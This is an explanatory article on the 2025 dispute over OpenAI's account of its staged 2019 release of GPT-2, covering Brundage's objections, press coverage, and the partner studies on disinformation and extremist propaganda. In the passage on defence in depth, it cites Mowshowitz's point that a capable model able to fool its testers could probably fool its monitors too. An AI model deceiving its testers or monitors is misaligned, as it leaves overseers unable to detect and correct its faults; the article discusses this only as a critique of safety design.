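# The dispute over OpenAI's 2025 safety statement and its account of GPT-2

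## What is the dispute about, and who is party to it?

In early March 2025 OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, published a statement of its safety principles titled *How we think about safety and alignment*. The statement discussed GPT-2, a text-writing program whose full version OpenAI had withheld from the public for most of 2019 for fear of misuse. It described that decision as "outsized caution" and linked it to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, replied on X that the company was rewriting history and that this belief had played no part in the decision. He also thought the passage put the burden of proof on people worried about a model, so that the company would release it unless they produced strong evidence of danger.

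The exchange consisted of a few sentences in a long document and a few posts in reply. Beatrice Nolan reported for Fortune that Brundage praised most of the statement but objected to its treatment of GPT-2 (*OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, 2025). OpenAI did not answer the magazine's request for comment, and Brundage declined to add anything.

### GPT-2 and open weights

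A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible next word (or, often, word fragment) is. To generate text, a computer picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a page. The model calculates its estimates from a great many stored numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. During training, the developer runs the model on existing text, compares each estimate with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. After enough training, the parameters hold whatever the model has learned about grammar, facts and style. Anyone who has the parameters and some fairly standard code can run the model.

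The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of the model, the company trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The filter for choosing pages was simple: somebody on the forum Reddit had linked to the page, and the link had earned at least three points from other users. OpenAI also trained three smaller versions, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. (Later documents give the third as 774 million; it is the same model.)

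GPT-2's output was striking by the standards of early 2019. Given an opening line, the model could continue in a matching style and stay coherent for a page or more, though a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI said about half the samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and warned that the model could do poorly on technical or obscure ones. GPT-2 also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and made mistakes about the physical world, such as describing fires burning under water.

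The test scores were uneven in the same way. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 got 70.7% right. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it got 63.2%, compared with a previous record of 59.2% and a human score above 95%. OpenAI had not trained it on either test. GPT-2 could also answer questions, summarise and translate with limited success, since web text contains many examples of these tasks, but specialised systems did all of them better. Its English-to-French translations scored slightly below word-for-word substitution.

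GPT-2 continued whatever text the user supplied. Unlike ChatGPT, it had not been trained to follow instructions. Developers could fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower body of text. OpenAI gave the example of a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which could write a review for a given star rating and product category. A dishonest seller could use such a tool to produce fake reviews, and in 2019 OpenAI worried mostly about this kind of misuse, including fake articles, impersonation and spam.

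A developer can let other people use a model by keeping the weights on its own computers and offering access through a website or a programming interface (an API), or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weights model. A developer that keeps the weights can see how people use the model, cut off a customer who is producing phishing e-mails, add a filter, or shut down the service. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights, because people can copy the file, pass it on and run it on machines the developer knows nothing about, even after the original link is taken down. Publication therefore can't be undone, while a developer that withholds the weights can still release them later. People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, and OpenAI accepted in the 2025 statement that anyone thinking of sharing the weights of a capable model should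 consider how a malicious party might modify it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, concluded from this that a company that keeps control of its models can release them much more aggressively and still behave responsibly, because it has better options if something goes wrong. The GPT-2 decisions of 2019 were about open weights, and in March 2025 GPT-2 was still the last language model whose weights OpenAI had published. A few weeks after the dispute, Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, announced a plan for a new open model, "our first since GPT-2", in a message that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

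### AGI, and releasing models in steps

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A system that could do an accountant's job one week and a chemist's the next would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not, however well it plays. Definitions differ in their details. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its contract with Microsoft reportedly added a profit of at least $100 billion to the definition, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* (October 2024), Brundage called AGI an overloaded phrase that suggests a more binary picture than makes sense.

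Much of the argument is about how AGI will arrive. On the discontinuous view, it comes as a jump. A laboratory's models handle only toy problems for years, and then a new one can run the laboratory. On the continuous view, AGI is one point in a series of steadily better systems. Assistants first draft single e-mails, then whole reports, then manage a project for a month, with no identifiable day on which everything changed. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it used to hold the discontinuous view and now holds the continuous one. The choice affects safety work because it affects how much a developer can learn from a weak model. If progress is continuous, problems with this year's model are a reasonable guide to next year's, but if AGI comes as a jump, handling today's model carefully is at best a rehearsal.

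Two ways of releasing models in steps also need keeping apart. Staged release is the term OpenAI adopted in May 2019 for publishing a family of models gradually, from the smallest to the largest, with time between the steps to study the effects. A developer might put out a model a tenth the size of its biggest one, watch for three months to see whether spammers take it up, and only then put out the next. (In her Fortune article Nolan uses the similar phrase "staged deployment" for something else, the practice of showing one model to a small group of testers before opening it to more people.)

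Iterative deployment is OpenAI's principle of releasing successive systems and learning from their use how to make the next ones safer. For example, if users discover that a chatbot will write scam letters when asked for them as part of a short story, the developer can train its next model to refuse. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), gave the idea a broader meaning, that society has to encounter, understand and absorb each new level of AI capability before the next one comes. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, in which case the company would "significantly change" its plans.

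In a staged release, all the models exist from the start, and the developer decides when to release each one. Under iterative deployment, the developer builds each system after people have been using the last one, so that experience can change the design as well as the release date. One of Brundage's disagreements with the 2025 statement is over whether the GPT-2 release was an early case of iterative deployment or an example of the outlook that iterative deployment replaced.

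### OpenAI and Miles Brundage

OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a research organisation, and its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It had no language model on sale in 2019, but in 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API while keeping the weights to itself. It released ChatGPT in November 2022. David Meyer (2024) wrote *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* for Fortune in October 2024, just after the company had raised $6.6 billion from investors at a valuation of $157 billion. He described a long drift towards the company's for-profit side and attributed it to the need for such sums.

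OpenAI has a financial interest in the answer. It earns revenue from the models it releases and risks losing customers to competitors while it waits, so an account of safety in which release itself does good is convenient for it. The Decoder remarked that the account fits the company's commercial strategy. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz more bluntly calls iterative deployment primarily a business case, as at every other company, though he thinks that for now the safety case happens to support the same choice. Brundage granted that commercial incentives also encourage safety in some ways, but doubted that they would be enough for risks that are new, diffuse, or improbable but very large.

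Brundage came to OpenAI in 2018 from academic research on technology and society. He had earned a doctorate at Arizona State University, held a postdoctoral post at Oxford, and worked at the US Department of Energy. At OpenAI he was first a research scientist on the policy team, then Head of Policy Research, and finally Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the executives and the board on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for more capable systems. By his account, the teams he led started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release, and drove its first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests OpenAI ran.

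Brundage announced his departure in a post on 23 October 2024 and left two days later. The reasons he gave were largely about independence. The limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, and he wanted to be less biased about the industry and to be seen that way. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he did not expect OpenAI's leadership to find this controversial. The exit was not hostile. Altman commented on a draft of the post, and Brundage still recommended the company as a place to work. OpenAI offered his next project funding, API credits and early access to models, but he had not yet decided whether to accept. Meyer suspected more friction than Brundage described in the post. OpenAI was breaking up the team Brundage led, and Meyer suggested that losing parts of his remit to newer and more senior hires may have finally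 prompted him to leave.

Brundage also has a more personal stake. He co-wrote the February 2019 announcement of GPT-2 with six others, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic. His name comes first on the May 2019 update that introduced staged release, and he co-wrote the longer report on the release, which OpenAI published that August and revised in November. When OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as outsized caution, it was therefore judging his work. He knows first-hand what the decision-makers discussed, and he has a record to defend. OpenAI published the 2025 statement without named authors, so outsiders cannot tell whether whoever wrote the passage on GPT-2 had also been in those discussions.

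### Timeline

- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter and writes in it that it expects safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future.
- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes only the smallest of the four models.
- May 2019: OpenAI publishes the 345-million-parameter model and adopts the term "staged release".
- August 2019: OpenAI publishes the 774-million-parameter model and the first version of its report on the release.
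- 5 November 2019: OpenAI publishes the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters.
- 2020: OpenAI begins to sell access to GPT-3 and keeps the weights private.
- 25 October 2024: Brundage leaves OpenAI.
- Early March 2025: OpenAI publishes the 2025 statement, Brundage objects on X, and Fortune reports the objections on 7 March.

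## What did OpenAI write, and what did its critics object to?

OpenAI presented *How we think about safety and alignment* as a snapshot of its current principles, and conceded near the top that some of its beliefs might be wrong. The document is more than two thousand words long but mentions GPT-2 in only one sentence, which is part of a short argument near the start about how AGI will arrive and what that means for releasing models. Nearly everything Brundage objected to is in that argument.

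### The disputed passage

OpenAI first described the discontinuous view it used to hold, in which AGI arrives suddenly. A developer who expects this can only practise for it, and OpenAI wrote that in such a world "safety lessons come from treating the systems of today with outsized caution" relative to how powerful they appear. Similarly, people leave the building during a fire drill because the habit will matter in a real fire, though the drill would seem excessive if judged only by the danger that day.

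GPT-2 is the example. OpenAI wrote that it took this approach when it "initially didn't release the model due to concerns about malicious applications".

OpenAI then described the continuous view it now holds, in which a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one. It wrote that in this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and said the view was why it had adopted iterative deployment. It expected this approach to improve understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and put AI's benefits in people's hands. It applied the idea to chain-of-thought models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. These models were fairly new at the time, and OpenAI thought they would matter a great deal and wanted to study them through their real-world use.

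OpenAI then compared the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, an inkblot that people interpret differently. People who expected AGI to come suddenly saw the release as bad for safety, while those who expected it to come gradually saw a chance to learn.

The argument ties each forecast about AGI to one attitude towards release. People who expect a jump are cautious with weak models, and people who expect gradual progress deploy and learn. That leaves no place for a developer with no particular theory of AGI who has built a good text generator, wonders whether spammers will want it, and puts out a small version first to see. Brundage's account of 2019 is close to that. OpenAI also moved rather quickly from learning about the current system to releasing it, when a developer can learn a good deal from tests behind closed doors. (Elsewhere in the document it describes such tests and says it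 runs them.)

The sentence about GPT-2 is hard to interpret because it contains two explanations for OpenAI's caution. The first is fear of malicious applications, which is a reason about GPT-2 itself, and OpenAI gave it in almost the same words when it announced the model in February 2019. The second is practising for AGI, which would be a reason for caution even if GPT-2 posed no danger. The two could be combined. Perhaps the staff feared misuse, and their picture of AGI led them to take that fear more seriously than the model warranted. Or perhaps the company meant that the fear of misuse gave it an opportunity to practise, which it would have wanted to do anyway. OpenAI didn't say which it meant and offered no detail from 2019 to support either reading.

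OpenAI didn't quite call the decision a mistake, either. A company that expects AGI to arrive suddenly has good reason to practice for it, so the caution could have been outsized and still sensible given that belief. But OpenAI went on to say that it had dropped the belief, and most readers will conclude that it had dropped the caution too. Nolan took the passage as a concession that some of the company's critics in 2019 had been right and that its worries about misuse had proved overblown. That may well be what OpenAI thought, though it didn't write about whether those worries had proved justified.

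Later in the statement, OpenAI sorted the failures it saw in current systems into human misuse, misaligned AI (systems whose behaviour departs from human values, instructions or intent) and societal disruption. Its examples of misuse include phishing, scams and personalised propaganda, which are similar to the impersonation, spam and fake articles it worried about in 2019. OpenAI described its earlier caution as outsized while still listing this kind of harm first, though the two positions are compatible because the models of 2025 were far more capable.

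The document then sets out five principles. Embracing uncertainty means treating safety as an empirical science and learning from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". Defence in depth means stacking safeguards, such as safety training, monitoring after release and information security, so that all of them would have to fail for something to go wrong. OpenAI took the idea from fields like aerospace and nuclear power. Methods that scale are techniques that improve as models do, such as using AI-written critiques to help people notice flaws in a model's output. Human control covers published rules for how OpenAI's models should behave, public input into those rules, and the ability to intervene in a system and deactivate it. Community effort covers publishing safety research, funding outside work, helping governments build expertise and making voluntary commitments.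 Only the first principle has much to do with GPT-2, because it includes iterative deployment.

### Two wordings of the passage

In March 2025 Mowshowitz copied long extracts from OpenAI's statement into his blog post, and these differ in several places from the version on OpenAI's page in June 2026.

| Subject | OpenAI's page, June 2026 | As Mowshowitz quoted it, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Caution in a discontinuous world | "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" | "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" |
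| The GPT-2 decision | "initially didn't release the model" | "didn't release the model" |
| Examples of societal disruption | "increasing social tensions and inequality" | "social tensions, disparities and inequality" |
| Name of the fifth principle | Community effort | Shared responsibility |

The current wording was in place by 7 March 2025, when Nolan quoted "outsized caution" in an article. Mowshowitz's post is from about the same time. His newsletter *AI 106 not so fast* lists it among the week's other posts and describes the week as that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had just released. Most likely, Mowshowitz copied the original text and OpenAI edited the page afterwards, within days of publishing it. The page has no revision note.

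Brundage posted his objections in the same few days, so the edit could have been a response to him, but the timing fits ordinary tidying equally well. The changes elsewhere in the document look like tidying. One involved the word "disparities" in the bullet on societal disruption, which nobody had complained about, as far as the coverage shows. The renaming of a principle also looks like tidying. Mowshowitz listed it as "Shared Responsibility" but headed his own discussion of it "Community Effort", so the version he read may have used both names, and a copy-editor would want to settle on one.

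The changes make the GPT-2 passage milder. "Disproportionate" caution means too much caution, whereas "outsized" caution might only mean a lot of it. In the version Mowshowitz quoted, a belief in sudden AGI simply "leads to" the caution, while the present version describes the caution as the source of safety lessons. Adding "initially" matters more, because without it a reader who didn't know the history could think OpenAI never released GPT-2. Neither version mentions the staged release, and both keep the claim Brundage disputed most firmly, that the release decision reflected a belief in sudden AGI.

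### What Brundage claimed

Brundage called the bulk of the document good but complained that OpenAI had rewritten the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". His thread, which Nolan quoted at length, contains several claims that need separate evidence, since some could be true while others are false.

One is about what OpenAI did. Brundage wrote in the thread that Nolan quoted, "The model was released incrementally, with lessons shared at each step." OpenAI's earlier documents support him on this point. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the post that accompanied the largest model in November 2019, OpenAI described the process as a "test case of a full staged release" and hoped that developers of later, more powerful models would find it useful.

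OpenAI was still describing the release this way in 2024, a year before the dispute. In a comment on open model weights to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, it repeated an earlier explanation that the stages were meant to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications for society and evaluate the effects of each release. It added that it "did not observe significant misuse effects", which gave it the confidence to publish the full weights. OpenAI was therefore presenting GPT-2 as a case of releasing something, watching what happened and then releasing more, whereas the 2025 statement uses GPT-2 as an example of the approach that came before this kind of learning. The 2025 statement also refers readers interested in open weights to a "2024 statement on open model weights", which is apparently this same comment.

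Brundage concluded that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. This goes slightly further than the facts support, because the lessons of a staged release come too late to change how the developer builds the models. But the release resembles iterative deployment enough to weaken a passage that uses GPT-2 to illustrate the opposite approach.

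Brundage also directly contradicted OpenAI's account of its motive. He asked what part of this had been "motivated by or premised on thinking of AGI as discontinuous", and answered, "None of it." His denial carries weight because he was in the discussions, but it doesn't settle the question. Some of his colleagues may have held views about AGI that influenced their judgment without ever coming up as a reason. The documents OpenAI wrote in 2019 are better evidence of its motives than anyone's memory six years later.

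"Many security experts at the time thanked us for this caution," he added. He named none of them in the posts that Nolan quoted, so readers have only his word for it. The thanks would also be compatible with OpenAI's account, because security experts might welcome a precaution that turned out to be larger than necessary. But the claim does count against the idea that the caution only made sense to people with a particular theory of AGI. A phishing specialist can worry about a machine that writes convincing e-mails without holding any view on how AGI will arrive.

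The burden-of-proof charge is about the future, and Brundage worded it as an impression:

> "It feels as if there is a burden of proof being set up"

He went on to describe a burden of proof under which people dismiss concerns as alarmist and the company will "just keep shipping" unless somebody produces "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems. Under this burden, the worried side has to produce the evidence, the evidence has to be overwhelming, and the danger has to be imminent. A company could impose one of these requirements without the others. For example, it might expect the worried side to make its case but accept a merely plausible one, or it might accept strong evidence of a danger that is years away.

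OpenAI didn't explicitly write any of this, and elsewhere in the document it recommends acting before risks have fully materialised. Brundage inferred an attitude from the way the company told the GPT-2 story, and the inference is reasonable, within limits. If a company holds a model back over possible misuse, sees little misuse and then describes the decision as excessive caution, its employees may well expect the next person who wants to wait to be called overcautious too. But Brundage's criticism doesn't depend entirely on why OpenAI held GPT-2 back. If minutes from 2019 showed that staff had discussed sudden AGI at length, he would be wrong about the motive but could still be right that people will learn from the passage to dismiss concern.

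He ended by writing that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would be asking why the company had written the post this way and what it hoped to achieve "by pooh-poohing caution in such a lopsided way". He didn't answer these questions in the posts that Nolan quoted.

### How the press reported the exchange

Journalists made both sides sound more definite than they were. Nolan wrote in her summary that Brundage saw the post as tipping OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is "incontrovertible evidence that they present an immediate danger". His own phrase was "overwhelming evidence", a lower standard, because such evidence can still leave a few informed people unconvinced. Incontrovertible evidence leaves no grounds for doubt, and hardly any forecast about a new technology could meet that standard. Nolan also dropped Brundage's hedge, "it feels as if", and wrote that he argued the revised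 history "serves to" bias the company, which comes closer to accusing it of intent. Her article quotes his actual words further down.

She also made OpenAI's position more pointed. She wrote that the company attributed its excessive concern to the assumptions of many of its safety researchers and policy staff. OpenAI wrote only "we" in the passage and singled out no team, though Brundage was on the policy team in 2019 and might reasonably have felt the remark was aimed at people like him.

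The Decoder, by contrast, gave a milder version of Brundage's criticism. In its summary, he argued that the gradual release already reflected the philosophy of "iterative development" and that many safety experts appreciated the careful approach, given the information available at the time. The summary omits his charge about the burden of proof, which is the main reason for anyone outside OpenAI to care. It also refers to safety experts where Brundage referred to security experts. In this field, "safety experts" usually suggests people who study how AI systems themselves might go wrong, while "security experts" suggests people who deal with attackers. The security experts' opinion was more relevant because OpenAI's stated worry was malicious use.

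Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative* reverses the two sides' positions. According to the article, OpenAI used GPT-2's cautious rollout as an example of its iterative deployment, and Brundage objected to the example. In fact, OpenAI used GPT-2 to illustrate the outlook it had given up, and Brundage considered the release an early case of iterative deployment.

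### Replies from OpenAI and former colleagues

OpenAI ended the document by inviting feedback, especially from "those who may not agree with OpenAI's current position". Brundage, who had first-hand knowledge, responded with objections, but the company did not answer Nolan's request for comment, and none of the press coverage quotes a reply from its staff. OpenAI kept using the document after he objected. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for testing models for severe risks, links to it, and the GPT-2 passage was still on the page in June 2026. We can't tell from this what the company thought of Brundage's objections, only that it did not remove the passage in response.

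Nolan's article doesn't quote any of Brundage's former colleagues on GPT-2 either, but it places the dispute in the context of a series of departures over safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the long-term risks of AI more capable than people, said when he left in 2024 that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was talking about the company's priorities in general, and his remark isn't evidence of what happened in 2019.

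Jack Clark, one of Brundage's co-authors on the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, looked back at the episode in June 2024, before the dispute began, in an essay that Willison quoted on his blog. Clark wrote that it is hard to predict when, on what scale and how severely a technology will cause harm. He called this a big problem for anyone who uses "imagined future risks" to "justify policy actions in the present". He also warned that governments rarely give back powers once they have them, so people should be extremely careful about granting any.

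Clark, who had helped announce the decision, was in some ways more critical of the thinking of 2019 than OpenAI would be nine months later. He described how careful people can talk themselves into acting too early, which gives OpenAI some support on the general point that forecasts of misuse can go beyond the evidence. But the weakness he identified was in predicting the timing and size of harms, and people can get those wrong whatever they believe about how AGI will arrive. Willison also noted that Clark still stood by the recommendation in the original GPT-2 paper.

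### Objections from outside the company

Other critics focused more on OpenAI's plans than on GPT-2. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the company hadn't made the case that its new standards were better than its earlier ones. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

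Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry, thought the document felt like "marketing". He saw it as a way to hype AGI and an excuse to "dump stuff in the real world" without first testing it in a closed environment where it can do no damage. On the text alone, the complaint about testing is too strong. OpenAI wrote that it assesses models before deployment as well as after, and that it might restrict a risky one to trusted users or test it only in secure settings. Marcus's real objection was that he didn't trust the company to do this. He said it had repeatedly put profit ahead of safety, and presumed this was part of the reason so many safety-minded employees had left. He also thought OpenAI's kind of "black box" technology could probably never be properly aligned, in which case no release policy would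 have satisfied him.

Mowshowitz, who wrote the most detailed response, thought the document was mostly very good and wanted the other leading laboratories to publish something similar. His main disagreement was with assumptions that have little to do with 2019. He argued that OpenAI took for granted that AI could remain a "mere tool" under human direction, although companies would be under extreme competitive pressure to give their systems more autonomy. In his view, OpenAI also assumed that ordinary economic life would survive, with private property still mattering and people still able to earn a living. He thought its list of possible failures therefore gave too little attention to a future in which people hand over control bit by bit because each step is convenient at the time, without anyone misusing AI or any AI disobeying.

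Mowshowitz also had a good objection to defence in depth. The failure rates of separate safeguards can be multiplied together only if the safeguards fail independently. If each of four safeguards misses one attack in ten, and the misses are unrelated, all four will miss the same attack about once in ten thousand tries. But if one skill is enough to get past every safeguard, the figure stays close to one in ten. He expected this to be the case for very capable models, since a model able to fool its testers could probably fool its monitors as well.

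He also questioned the ChatGPT example. OpenAI claimed that people judged the release by whether they expected AGI to come suddenly or gradually. Mowshowitz replied that the main effects of ChatGPT were a huge increase in interest and spending on AI, more money and attention for OpenAI, and the company's transformation into a product business. Someone could welcome or regret all of these effects whether they expected AGI to come suddenly or gradually. If he is right, OpenAI twice within a few paragraphs, first with GPT-2 and then with ChatGPT, presented a disagreement about the consequences of releasing a particular model as a disagreement about the shape of progress towards AGI.

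His position on GPT-2 was close to Brundage's. He recalled that the demand in 2019 was for OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, with open weights, when nobody understood what the effects might be. The effects turned out to be minor. "The concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight," he wrote. He thought the point of proceeding in steps was to test the effects while the company could still change course. He was willing to call the decision a mistake, at least in passing, but he worried that the company remembered only having looked silly and had never worked out exactly what the mistake was.

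## How was GPT-2 released in 2019?

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps over nearly nine months. Meanwhile, it shared the larger models with outside researchers, watched online forums for signs of misuse and tested ways of detecting machine-written text. It first announced this plan in May, after the release had begun.

| Date in 2019 | Model published | Published with it | Still withheld | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
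|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters (first reported as 117) | Technical paper, code for generating text | Three larger models, training data, training code | Fear of misuse on a large scale |
| May | 355 million (first reported as 345) | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector | Two larger models, except from partners | Less risky than the full model, and many others could build one like it |
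| 20 August | 774 million (first reported as 762) | First version of the report, template for a sharing agreement | Full model, except from partners | Little sign of misuse, useful applications |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector | None of the models | Barely more convincing than the previous model, no strong evidence of misuse |

The sizes vary between documents because, as OpenAI explained on the model's GitHub page, its original parameter counts were wrong.

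### February: a small model and a promise

In the announcement, OpenAI cited fear of misuse and wrote, "we are not releasing the trained model". It instead published a model about 8% of the size of the full one.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer organisations would be able to do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish. It promised only to discuss its strategy for the larger models publicly again in six months.

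Readers in February therefore had no particular reason to expect three more releases. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation that draws on interviews with researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, Shevlane writes that the policy at first looked like "partial release", though OpenAI's promise of further discussion hinted that it might return to the question. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the company "revised its stance" in May.

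OpenAI's later documents present the staged release as the plan from the start. In November OpenAI wrote of continuing with "our original staged release plan". The final version of the company's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), described the February release as the first stage of a process OpenAI had already chosen. The staff may well have had further steps in mind from the beginning, but they didn't publish such a plan at the time.

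Both accounts from 2025 are incomplete. OpenAI's remark that it "initially didn't release the model" matches what happened in February but omits the following nine months. Brundage's description of an incremental release matches the nine months as a whole, but it makes the first step look like part of a sequence that the company had not yet announced. OpenAI's actions from May onwards are good evidence that it was learning as it went, but weaker evidence of why it withheld the model in February.

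### May: the plan gets a name

In May OpenAI updated the original post to announce that it would release the models in stages and share the larger ones privately with partners. It published the 355-million-parameter model and roughly 250,000 machine-written samples for each combination of model and generation setting, so that people could study the output of the models they couldn't download.

The company thought the new model was riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, because it was harder to get coherent text from the new model than from the full one. It also thought that many others could already train a similar model, in which case withholding this one would achieve little.

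OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed in its release decision. They included how easily different users could produce coherent text with each size of the model, and how much human effort this took. OpenAI also considered when other groups were likely to replicate and publish the model, how people were using the smaller one, what experts inferred about uses that nobody could observe, and how strongly people wanted the model for good purposes. The list also included demonstrations of possible misuse, such as OpenAI's own generator of fake reviews, and advice from people outside the company. OpenAI gave no weights or thresholds for these factors and was still uncertain about some of them, so nobody could have predicted from the list when the next model would appear.

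### August and November: the larger models

In August, OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter model even though research had given it some reasons to hold back. Readers found GPT-2's articles almost as convincing as real ones, and detectors were not good enough to rely on. OpenAI wrote that the results on readers made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". But it had found little evidence of misuse, and people were using the smaller models in useful tools that completed code or corrected grammar. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August model could change this.

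OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019. One reason it gave was the small difference in credibility between that model's output and the next largest model's. It also wanted to complete its test case of a staged release, even though larger language models had come out since August. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results anyway. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to publish.

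A weakness of the argument from credibility is that it compares the new model with the one already public, so the August release made the November release easier to justify. A developer that covered the same range in ten smaller steps could find each model only slightly more convincing than the last, and end up publishing a model it would never have released in one step. OpenAI did have other evidence in November, including the results of its search for misuse, but that evidence also had gaps.

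### What the research partners found

OpenAI named four partners. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined how well detectors identify text from fine-tuned models.

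According to the summary of the terms that Solaiman and colleagues published, partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and could not pass it on. They had to update OpenAI every four weeks and submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The terms limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Some partners received the model itself, while others could only generate text through a secure interface.

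The Cornell and Middlebury researchers also co-authored OpenAI's report, so they were closer to collaborators than to outside auditors. Their studies are the only partner studies with results in the November version.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her collaborator Miles McCain ran two kinds of experiment. In the earlier one, they gave three sizes of GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article and had each generate twenty continuations, from which they picked the three or four most readable. Readers judged the selected texts from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger models was about 75%, statistically similar to the real article's. In August, OpenAI had quoted results from one group of readers, 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the newspaper. Because the researchers selected the texts by hand, the experiment tested what a propagandist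 could achieve if a person discarded the bad drafts.

The second experiment used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other unwanted text. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

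The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. The 0.19-point difference between the two largest models was too small to be statistically significant with this many readers. However, readers rated more of the largest model's stories very highly, giving it 19 perfect scores out of 200, compared with 14 for the second-largest model.

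The comments help explain why the scores were so close. Many readers noticed mistakes but excused them because the story seemed plausible overall. Others were less forgiving, including one who complained that a story from the smallest of the three models described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that a machine might have been the author.

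These experiments show that GPT-2 could produce passable news text without much help, but not that it could change anyone's mind. The second experiment used only one news event. Kreps and McCain also reported no score for the human-written article on the ten-point scale, so readers can't tell how far 6.91 is from the score ordinary journalism would get.

The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, studied whether an extremist group could use GPT-2 to write propaganda. They assembled four collections of text: manifestos by five white supremacist attackers, translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings (including 22 issues of the magazine *Green Anarchy*), and Marxist-Leninist works by Lenin, Mao and others. They fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on each collection and generated about 50 passages from each resulting model, all beginning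 with "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They then fed the last sentence back in as a new prompt, three times, to see whether the model could keep to its theme.

It mostly could. Ideology was hard to measure directly, so the researchers compared the most distinctive words in each model's output and had an algorithm sort the passages by topic. The passages separated fairly cleanly along ideological lines. The models sometimes lapsed, as when the white supremacist one called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to its attack on Islam. The researchers traced this to a manifesto that set out arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them.

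The experiment showed that fine-tuning for propaganda was feasible and apparently not very difficult, but it did not show whether the results would have persuaded or recruited anybody. The team still planned to ask extremism experts and ordinary readers to tell the real texts from the fake ones.

### Watching for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill or money, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. People in the middle tier could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a tool for producing web spam. The top tier consisted of "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state.

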